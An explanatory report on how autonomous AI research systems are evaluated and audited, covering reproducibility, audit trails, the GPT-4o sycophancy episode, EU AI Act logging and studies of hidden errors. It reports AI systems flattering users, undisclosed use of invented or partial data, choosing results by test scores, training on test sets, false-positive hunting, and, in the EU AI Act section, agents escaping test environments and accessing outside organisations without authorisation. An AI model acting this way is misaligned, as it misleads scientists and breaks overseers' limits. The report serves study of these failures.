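# Evaluation methods and audit trails for autonomous AI systems used in scientific research

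## Autonomous research systems and the meaning of reproducibility

An autonomous research system is an AI system that chooses its own next actions in at least one stage of research, such as designing or running an experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a similar definition, which excludes systems where a person drives every step and the model only answers. The popular term "AI scientist" usually refers to a more ambitious system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out a whole study with minimal human supervision. Most current systems run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text and computer code.

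Readers of a paper by an autonomous research system, like readers of any other paper, need to know what happened, check the claims and obtain the result again if it matters. A human author can usually explain by email why an experiment was left out of the final draft. When software did the work and nobody watched, readers can learn the reason only if it was recorded at the time.

### The main systems

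Automated research is older than language models. The robot scientist Adam, which its builders commissioned at the end of 2005, worked on known yeast enzymes whose genes were unknown. As *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes, Adam derived candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism and ran growth experiments to study them. It also logged its hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* calls such records a natural by-product of the way a robot scientist works. Adam's hypotheses were already formal statements, so recording them took little extra effort. With a language model, which works in loose prose and new code, someone has to build the record deliberately.

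The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, was the first of the LLM systems to handle every step from idea to manuscript. The first version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*) starts from a human-written code template and produces a machine learning paper for less than $15. The second version (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*) writes its own starting code and explores many experiments in parallel.

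Other systems divide the labour differently. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes a research idea from a person and returns a report and the code behind it. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) needs only 10 to 15 reference papers to start and also produces code and a paper. According to *AutoSOTA* (2026), DeepScientist treats discovery as Bayesian optimization, using the results so far to estimate which trial is most worth running next. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) takes a dataset and a broad objective, then runs data analysis and literature search in parallel, in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. It cites a code notebook or a publication for every statement in its reports. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google system, ties each claim to its evidence while it writes and checks the draft against that evidence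 before release. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) lets scientists ask questions about the saved record between rounds of autonomous work, then pick or replace the hypothesis.

In late 2026, autonomous research systems compete with specialists in fields where a computer can run or check the whole experiment. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, report that a newer Google system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave off-the-shelf coding agents a scope but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect to spend months reviewing. They add that most research does not yet happen this way. Everyday use of AI is common, though, and people have to check the output. They cite a survey of 637 American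 and British scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Laboratory science is moving more slowly. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, identify several AI findings that laboratories have confirmed, but call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

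### One study from prompt to paper

A study that The AI Scientist-v2 wrote for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, shows the usual stages. Yamada and colleagues submitted it with the organisers' cooperation and published an account of how it was produced.

The human team set the topic by giving the system instructions based on the theme of the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. The system returned about twenty ideas. The team then asked for ideas closer to real-world uses, got about twenty more, and chose three from the pool. One of the three was to penalise a neural network during training whenever its internal representation of the input changes a lot from one step to the next, which may help it cope better with new combinations of familiar parts.

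While generating ideas, the system could query Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and judge whether a proposal was new. This stage produced a short structured text with a title, a hypothesis and a list of planned experiments. The plan named two standard test sets for this kind of generalization, along with machine translation and turning questions into formal queries, but the finished paper reports experiments on synthetic arithmetic expressions. Plans change in human research too, and this change may have had a good reason, but readers can only ask about it if the plan was kept.

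The experiments ran in four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the main experiments, and ablations, in which the system removes one component at a time to see whether it matters. Within each stage, the system searched a tree of attempts, called nodes. For each node, a language model wrote a plan and a Python script, which the software ran immediately. If the script crashed, the system stored the error message and marked the node as buggy. If it ran, the system saved the measurements, drew plots and passed them to a second model that can read images, which could also send the node back for unclear labels or misleading graphics. With a fixed probability, the system next tried to repair a buggy node; otherwise it extended the working node that a language model judged most promising. The system stored each node's script, plan, error trace, running time,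 measurements, figures, feedback from both models and final status.

A language model and the research team both helped select which results reached the paper. At the end of each stage, the model picked the best node, the next stage grew from it, and the other branches stopped. The system reran the selected nodes with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) to obtain averages and standard deviations. The team ran the whole pipeline several times for each idea, received a complete manuscript each time, and submitted the one they found most coherent and scientifically sound. Nobody edited its code, results or text, but a reader who has only the paper cannot tell how many manuscripts it was chosen from.

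The paper reported that the penalty did not significantly help and sometimes did harm. Three reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. The two other manuscripts scored too low to be accepted.

### Names for the parts of the record

A *run* is one execution of a system on one research task, from instruction to final output. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a budget and instructions. In the workshop study, the harness included the tree search, the Python interpreter and the connection to Semantic Scholar. Usage varies a little, and *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) uses "research harness" only for the component that coordinates reading, ideas, experiments and writing.

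A *trace* is the time-ordered log of a run, including its model calls, tool calls, outputs, errors and human interventions. An *artifact* is any object the run produces or uses, such as a script, a data file, a figure or a draft. *Provenance* is the recorded history of how an artifact was made, from what and by whom. For example, the provenance of an accuracy value in the workshop paper would lead from the sentence back to a plot, then to the saved measurements, and then to the training script and the dataset. W3C PROV, a common standard for such histories, describes them in terms of entities, activities and agents. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that a reader can query this kind of record for the sources that support a particular claim.

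A *claim* here is a single checkable statement. Meng and colleagues distinguish claims about what a cited work found, claims that give a number, claims about the method, and conclusions that rest on other claims. For example, "We use a 3-layer MLP" (a simple neural network) is a claim about the method and can be checked against the code.

An *audit trail* is a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct a run and check the claims based on it. A log that its owner can edit without detection, or that begins only after the failed attempts, is a trace but not an audit trail.

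An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another system's output. The one in Agent Laboratory scores each candidate program from 0 to 1 by how well the code and its output match the research plan. An *audit agent* is an AI agent, separate from the one that did the research, that searches the record to test claims. Queen and colleagues' audit agents can open earlier states of the project and rerun analyses. A judge can work by reading alone, which costs less but makes it easier to fool with good prose.

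### Reproduction and replication

A *reproduction* obtains a study's result again using the study's own data, code and methods, or as much of them as the authors released. For example, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos measurements of brain chemicals from mice in which researchers had induced a protective, torpor-like cooling. The original analysis was not yet public. Kosmos also found that the cooling mainly altered the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched those of the original analysis, and the sizes of the changes agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is good evidence that the analysis was sound, but it is no evidence about the mice themselves, because a faulty instrument would have affected both analyses.

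A *replication* tests a finding with new data or an independent experiment. Replicating the cooling study would require new mice. The workshop paper provides a small computational example. It reported 100% accuracy for one type of network on its arithmetic task, but accuracy dropped significantly when Yamada and colleagues tested more complex tasks. They attributed the perfect score mainly to the original task being easy.

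The literature uses "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently, and some fields have reversed their meanings. The Kosmos paper uses both terms for the same comparison. In The AI Scientist-v2, a "replication node" only repeats an experiment with a new random seed, while in some benchmarks replication means that an agent rebuilds a published paper's result. Checking which of the data, code and method stayed the same is safer than relying on the label.

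### Transparency, reproducibility and validity

Three properties of a study are easy to confuse. A study is *transparent* if its record is available, *reproducible* if others can obtain the result again, and *valid* if its claim is true.

A study can be transparent without being reproducible. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. If the developers publish everything, including the log, the study is fully transparent, but anyone who repeats the experiment will fail to get the 4.2-point gain. Publishing the log lets readers find the error, but only if they check it. Queen and colleagues therefore treat auditability as a requirement beyond transparency, meaning that people must be able to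 question the record, trace a claim and rerun an analysis without reading millions of lines of logs and code.

A result can also be the same on every run and still mislead. Yamada and colleagues examined the workshop paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Testing a network on examples it has already seen measures memory as well as generalization. Rerunning the code on the same data should give much the same accuracy, which will be just as hard to interpret.

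Kosmos links every statement in its reports to code or literature, but the statements can still be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them through their own analyses and searches, without seeing the linked evidence. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. Three reports are a small sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a lower rate for interpretive statements is to be expected, because no single notebook or paper settles them.

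### Precision, recall and F1

Several studies of error-finding report an F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real errors. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of the 100 claims in a draft are wrong. An auditor flags 25 claims, 15 of which are wrong.

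- Precision is 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

Accuracy alone would make this auditor look better than it is. It classified 85 of the 100 claims correctly by catching 15 errors and leaving 70 sound claims alone. But an auditor that flagged nothing would reach 80% accuracy without finding a single error, and its F1 would be zero. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real data. Its automated reviewer predicts which conference papers were accepted, so accepted papers take the place of errors. On papers from 2017 to 2024, a rule that rejects everything has the same accuracy as the reviewer, 0.65, but an F1 of 0.00 compared with the reviewer's 0.62.

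An F1 score means little unless the reader knows what share of the test items were errors, and experimenters who plant the errors choose that share. In the draft above, an auditor that flags all 100 claims gets a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. If 50 of the claims were wrong instead of 20, its F1 would be 0.67, the same as that of the auditor that did some checking.

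## How evaluation for science differs from evaluation of consumer AI products

Companies judge a consumer assistant mainly by how well it serves its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new versions of ChatGPT. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. Staff talked to the model and judged how it felt, in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests checked whether the model would help with serious harm or give bad answers on subjects such as suicide. If a version passed, OpenAI released it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The company then looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

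Companies also measure retention (how many users come back) and task completion, such as whether the user got working code. After release, they learn from incident reports. In the EU, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains.

These methods work well for many everyday tasks because a person who asks for a recipe or a polite email can tell whether the result is good. They work less well when the user cannot see an error or does not want to be told about it.

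### When approval is the measure

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained the update partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

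The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because users approved. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied on the same kind of signal as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, however it earns them. A scientist who asks an assistant whether a favourite hypothesis fits the data is in a similar position to those users, since the answer the scientist hopes for may not be the correct one.

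Preference leaderboards turn side-by-side votes into a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The highest of 27 noisy scores will usually overstate how good that model is, even if every vote is honest.

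General preferences probably don't carry over to research either. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings. The team then tested whether automated methods could tell which of two hypotheses the same scientist had found more novel. Three leading reward models, which learn to predict the outputs people prefer, performed near chance. A model that the team trained on the scientists' own ratings beat the leading judge models by up to 27%, so preference models can learn something about expert taste from experts' ratings. But a hypothesis that scientists like may still be false.

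### What science needs instead

Users of consumer AI products rate each response as a whole, and a response can be good despite a small error. Evaluators need to check a research report claim by claim, because a reader may take one number from it and ignore the rest. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, notes that few benchmarks allow this. It identifies MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine learning research, as the first that lets outsiders directly examine where each reported number came from, because its developers released all the files from every run.

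The judge should be an independent expert, since the person who ordered the work may want a particular answer or lack the knowledge to check it. Expertise alone is not enough. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered them less novel. A language model can't simply replace the expert either. The LLM judges in the same study placed nearly everything in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two of the judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human ones. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, though human and AI reviewers of whole papers also disagree.

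Evaluators can often score a consumer assistant on questions with known answers, but a new scientific finding has no answer key. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can serve as a substitute because, as Ding and colleagues note, it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Physical experiments also provide an outside check, but only if the measurements are sound. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned how it had identified them. Without an outside check, an evaluator has to examine the data, code and reasoning.

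Scientific errors are also harder to withdraw than errors in consumer AI products. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a consumer error can reach far more people than most papers do, and it can do serious harm. But OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version within days. Once later studies have relied on a scientific error, nobody can withdraw it from all of them, and some of their authors may never hear of the correction.

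Science also needs a record of failed attempts. A company has little reason to tell users how many versions of a product it discarded, because they can judge the one they received. But the meaning of a research result depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each test of it has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. In 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only a positive test will mistake it for a real effect.

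Language models may worsen the shortage of negative results earlier, when researchers choose what to test. Bao and colleagues looked for hypotheses that predict no effect where others might expect one. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed one, no model did. This may be because journals prefer positive findings and models learn from what journals publish.

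Consumer products change often, usually for good reasons, but this is a problem for research. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) lists changing models and undocumented settings among the new obstacles to reproducibility. During the week of the GPT-4o episode, a scientist who ran the same analysis in ChatGPT every day could have used the old model, the update, the update with new instructions and then the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. Unless the scientist had recorded the exact version and settings, nobody could have traced a change in the results to a change in the model.

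Even a fixed version becomes unavailable when its provider retires it, but other scientists may question a paper decades later. The record therefore has to outlast the product, as regulated laboratories already know from their record-keeping rules. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a record. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* warns that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that the agent faces no consequences if its explanation is unreliable.

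The table compares typical practice for consumer products with what research requires.

| | Consumer assistant | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A response or conversation | A single claim |
| Judge | The user, company staff or an automated test | An expert independent of the work |
| Correct answer | Often known for test questions; otherwise the user's satisfaction | Usually unknown; needs a proof, a new experiment or a check of the evidence |
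| Cost of an error | Falls mainly on users; the company can withdraw the version | Passes into later studies and is hard to remove |
| Failed attempts | The company can keep them private | Readers need them to interpret the result |
| Model version | Changes often, sometimes without notice | Fixed during a study and recorded exactly |
| Record | Kept for as long as the product or the law needs it | Available for as long as others rely on the result |

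### What scientists told Ai2

Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). It asked where they would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would want before trusting agents with their own studies. Ai2 found the researchers through a network from its earlier survey work. All 17 were in the United States, and Ai2 called the study exploratory, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). A group this small cannot show how common a view is among scientists, but it can reveal needs that a product test would miss.

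Several participants already checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Checking the answer alone would not reveal this selective retrieval, because every citation could be accurate. Researchers may also need details about the run that a finished report may not include: which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it opened along the way.

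Some participants asked for stronger privacy and access controls on sensitive information about people in studies. A political scientist said that limits on what an AI system may discuss could obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses. A refusal that looks prudent in a consumer safety test could therefore count as a failure in this field.

Interviewees differed on which tasks they would delegate to AI. One biologist would not use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw a use for it in writing routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Some interviewees welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work.

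Participants also wanted somebody to remain responsible for the results. Pennock (2026) argues similarly in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an agent cannot be an author because it cannot bear moral responsibility. On this view, the scientists who use the agent must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work.

Ai2 proposes new tests based on the interviews. One would check whether an agent that reviews the literature overlooks contradictory evidence. Another would check whether a coding agent opens files outside its permitted scope, even if its code works. Ai2 has not yet developed these tests with scientists.

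### Where the two kinds of evaluation overlap

Much consumer product testing is also useful for science. Leaked patient data does the same harm whichever kind of system it came from. Cost matters too, because a laboratory will skip a check it cannot afford. Usability can also help with verification. In the user study in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. The agent showed them a checklist of planned steps before it acted, so they could change the plan. Such features make checking easier, but a user who sees a citation and does not open it becomes more confident without having checked the claim.

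Both kinds of evaluation apply to general assistants, which many scientists now use for research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. The scientists reported substantial demand for ways to verify its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the figure does not measure how much went unchecked.

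An AI research assistant has to pass both product and scientific evaluations. A laboratory needs it to be secure, affordable and easy to use, and the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after the GPT-4o episode are relevant to any scientist who asks it to criticise an idea. But a good product score cannot establish that a particular claim in a paper produced with the assistant is correct.

### Logging and research under the EU AI Act

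Article 12 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to retain the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.

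These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The law postponed the high-risk rules from their original date of 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

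Even then, the Act will probably require few autonomous research systems to keep these logs, because its list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not scientific research as such. Six months would also be a short time to keep the evidence for a paper.

The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

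The "sole purpose" requirement is the difficult part of Article 2(6). *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* observes that purposes change and original intent is hard to prove, so a company could present a commercial system as research to avoid regulation. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the exemption narrowly. The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither, and only scientific research falls under Article 2(6). Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions and treats work such as scaling up production as product-oriented. Other scholars compare the exemption with EU data protection law, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes privately funded work.

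On the narrow reading, the Act still covers a general assistant when a scientist uses it, because research is not the assistant's only purpose. A system like The AI Scientist is harder to classify because it combines a harness made for research with general-purpose language models. Pistillo treats such combinations as an open question. The Act's wording might exempt the research system but still cover the model inside it.

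Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is now the subject of a dispute about safety tests. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August, sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides of the dispute from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

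Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The dispute concerns agents that get out of their testing environments, and neither side argues that the Act requires research logs from an agent that stays inside.

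## Errors that a finished paper does not show

A reader with only the finished paper can check whether its numbers add up and its citations exist. It is much harder to tell which datasets the system passed over, whether it ran the method the paper describes, or how many results it discarded. Ding and colleagues point out that a claim in an AI-written manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can repeat, or a result picked from many attempts.

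### The first AI Scientist

Early systems made many errors that a careful reader could see. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to research ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. Five of twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its own code. The other seven led to manuscripts, several with missing figures, repeated sections or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

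Beel and colleagues found some errors only because they also had the code and the results. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment concerned k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests a model on each part in turn, and a variant called e-fold. The system planned to try e-fold with two, three, four and five folds, but its code kept the number at two. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The results made e-fold look superior, which is impossible because it can save energy but not improve performance.

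The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, often because they used a single small dataset, but it missed the serious flaws. The evaluation was small, covering one topic and one code template, and the model is now more than two years old. Later systems write cleaner papers, so readers see fewer warning signs.

### A task that no model has seen

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden errors in two later systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They used each system's default models, but replaced a retired code-writing model with OpenAI's o3-mini.

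Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, so that familiar datasets would not distort their tests. The models' training text probably includes popular datasets and the papers about them, so a system might score well from memory, or choose a dataset because it is famous. Each item in the task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "the number of squares is even", to decide whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The research system has to design and train a program that learns to predict the labels from examples.

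As far as the team knew, nothing like these datasets existed online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Inventing the task also let the team control the difficulty of the data, the share of wrong labels and the best score a legitimate method could reach.

### Choice of benchmark

A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. To see whether the systems did this, the team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. Each system did this 1,000 times with the previous best score for each dataset shown and 1,000 times without. Easier datasets had higher scores, so the scores hinted at difficulty.

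In the 945 runs with scores where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time. Without the scores, it did so 79.6% of the time. The order was random, so this did not favour easy data, but a dataset's position on a list is not a valid reason to choose it.

The AI Scientist-v2 named its datasets in only 350 of the 1,000 research ideas it wrote when given the scores. Of those choices, 47.1% came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When it was not given the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. A paper that used four of these datasets could look reasonable to a reader who did not know about the other 16.

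### Leakage and undisclosed data

For the leakage test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that has learned the true rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so it will score 80% or 70%. A score well above that suggests that the system used the test answers during training. They ran each system 20 times.

The team found no peeking at test data in either system. But six runs beat the ceiling, and the code showed that the systems had used only part of the data they were given or had made up new data. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs, which is possible on invented data because it need not contain any flipped labels. One Agent Laboratory run also used invented data but scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%, so the problem could not be detected from the score.

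Neither of the two affected Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of data, and The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes left it out too. A reader would see 100% as a large improvement on the previous best of 80%, although the two numbers come from different data. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Human researchers also try out code on small samples, which is harmless as long as they don't report the trial as the full test.

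None of these 40 runs involved peeking, but other agents have done it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes cheating in PostTrainBench, where newer coding agents train a small language model to do better on a given test. Some agents trained the model on the test set.

### Choice of metric

The third test offered two equally reasonable measures of success. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives a sequence more weight if it contains more different shapes:

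SWA = Σ Cᵢ × correctᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, from 1 to 4, and correctᵢ is 1 if the program labelled the sequence correctly and 0 if not. Colour-weighted accuracy counts colours instead. The team then mislabelled 30% of the test sequences that had all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or 30% of those with all four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. When the four-shape sequences were mislabelled, a simple baseline program scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour. A system that picks flattering metrics would report only the higher score.

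Neither system followed this pattern, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the labels had been changed to its disadvantage. When the colour-weighted score came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither score in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting, and used other measures such as F1 or training loss instead. These arbitrary choices still make a result hard to compare with earlier work.

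### Choosing results by their test scores

Machine learning researchers normally train a program on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the validation set), and use the test set only once, at the end. If they choose a version by its test score, that score no longer measures how well the program handles new data.

To find out how the two systems choose experiments, the team picked five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects per system. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. The team then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. They ran the component that selects the best experiment ten times on the original and ten times on the altered version of each set, for 200 trials per condition for each system.

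| Candidate selected, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the inversion, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst candidate in 49% of trials, which it had never done before. The inversion would have made no difference if the systems had relied only on training and validation results, so this is strong evidence that test scores influence the choice. Real experiments rarely have such contradictory scores, so 49% is not an estimate of how many papers this selection distorts.

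The size of the distortion depends on how many results the system can choose from. Suppose it tries five methods that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and that each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.163 on average, so the expected best score is

70 + 2 × 1.163 ≈ 72.3%.

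The paper would report a gain of 2.3 points from a method that is no better than the others. That method would score 70% on average on fresh test data. With 20 equally good methods, the expected best score is about 73.7%, and with 100 it is about 75.0%.

The noise is rarely independent, because methods tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of five falls to about 71.6%. The size of the test set matters more. Noise of 2 points is typical of a test with about 525 items, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 525) ≈ 0.02. With the 10,000 items in the team's own test set, the noise would be under half a point and the best of five would average only 70.5%. A system that tests on a small subset without disclosing it therefore also increases the bias from picking the best score.

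### Selection by newer models

The same problem appears in models from late 2026. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. A standard test fixed in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. This request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so an agent with a fixed plan should report far fewer false positives. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they ran.

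Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses an advantage of agents over people: an agent can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the agent's original analysis code on each. This divides the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one and those where it is higher. Fresh copies of the agent then get the original instructions and samples from both groups, and the researchers count how often they choose the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

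p × λ, where λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis, given a p-value at least this low) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis).

If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks this good, λ is 2, and the correction doubles a p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a good result is therefore weak evidence. Correcting for this search requires many repeat runs, continued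 access to the same model, and agents that describe their analyses accurately.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) compared four agents with a conventional statistical test on simulated financial forecasts. When no forecast could beat the benchmark, all four agents reported success more often than the test did. Once the false positive rates were made equal, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at finding real effects, and the fourth, an open-weight model, was worse. A clear advantage there might have made the extra false positives acceptable.

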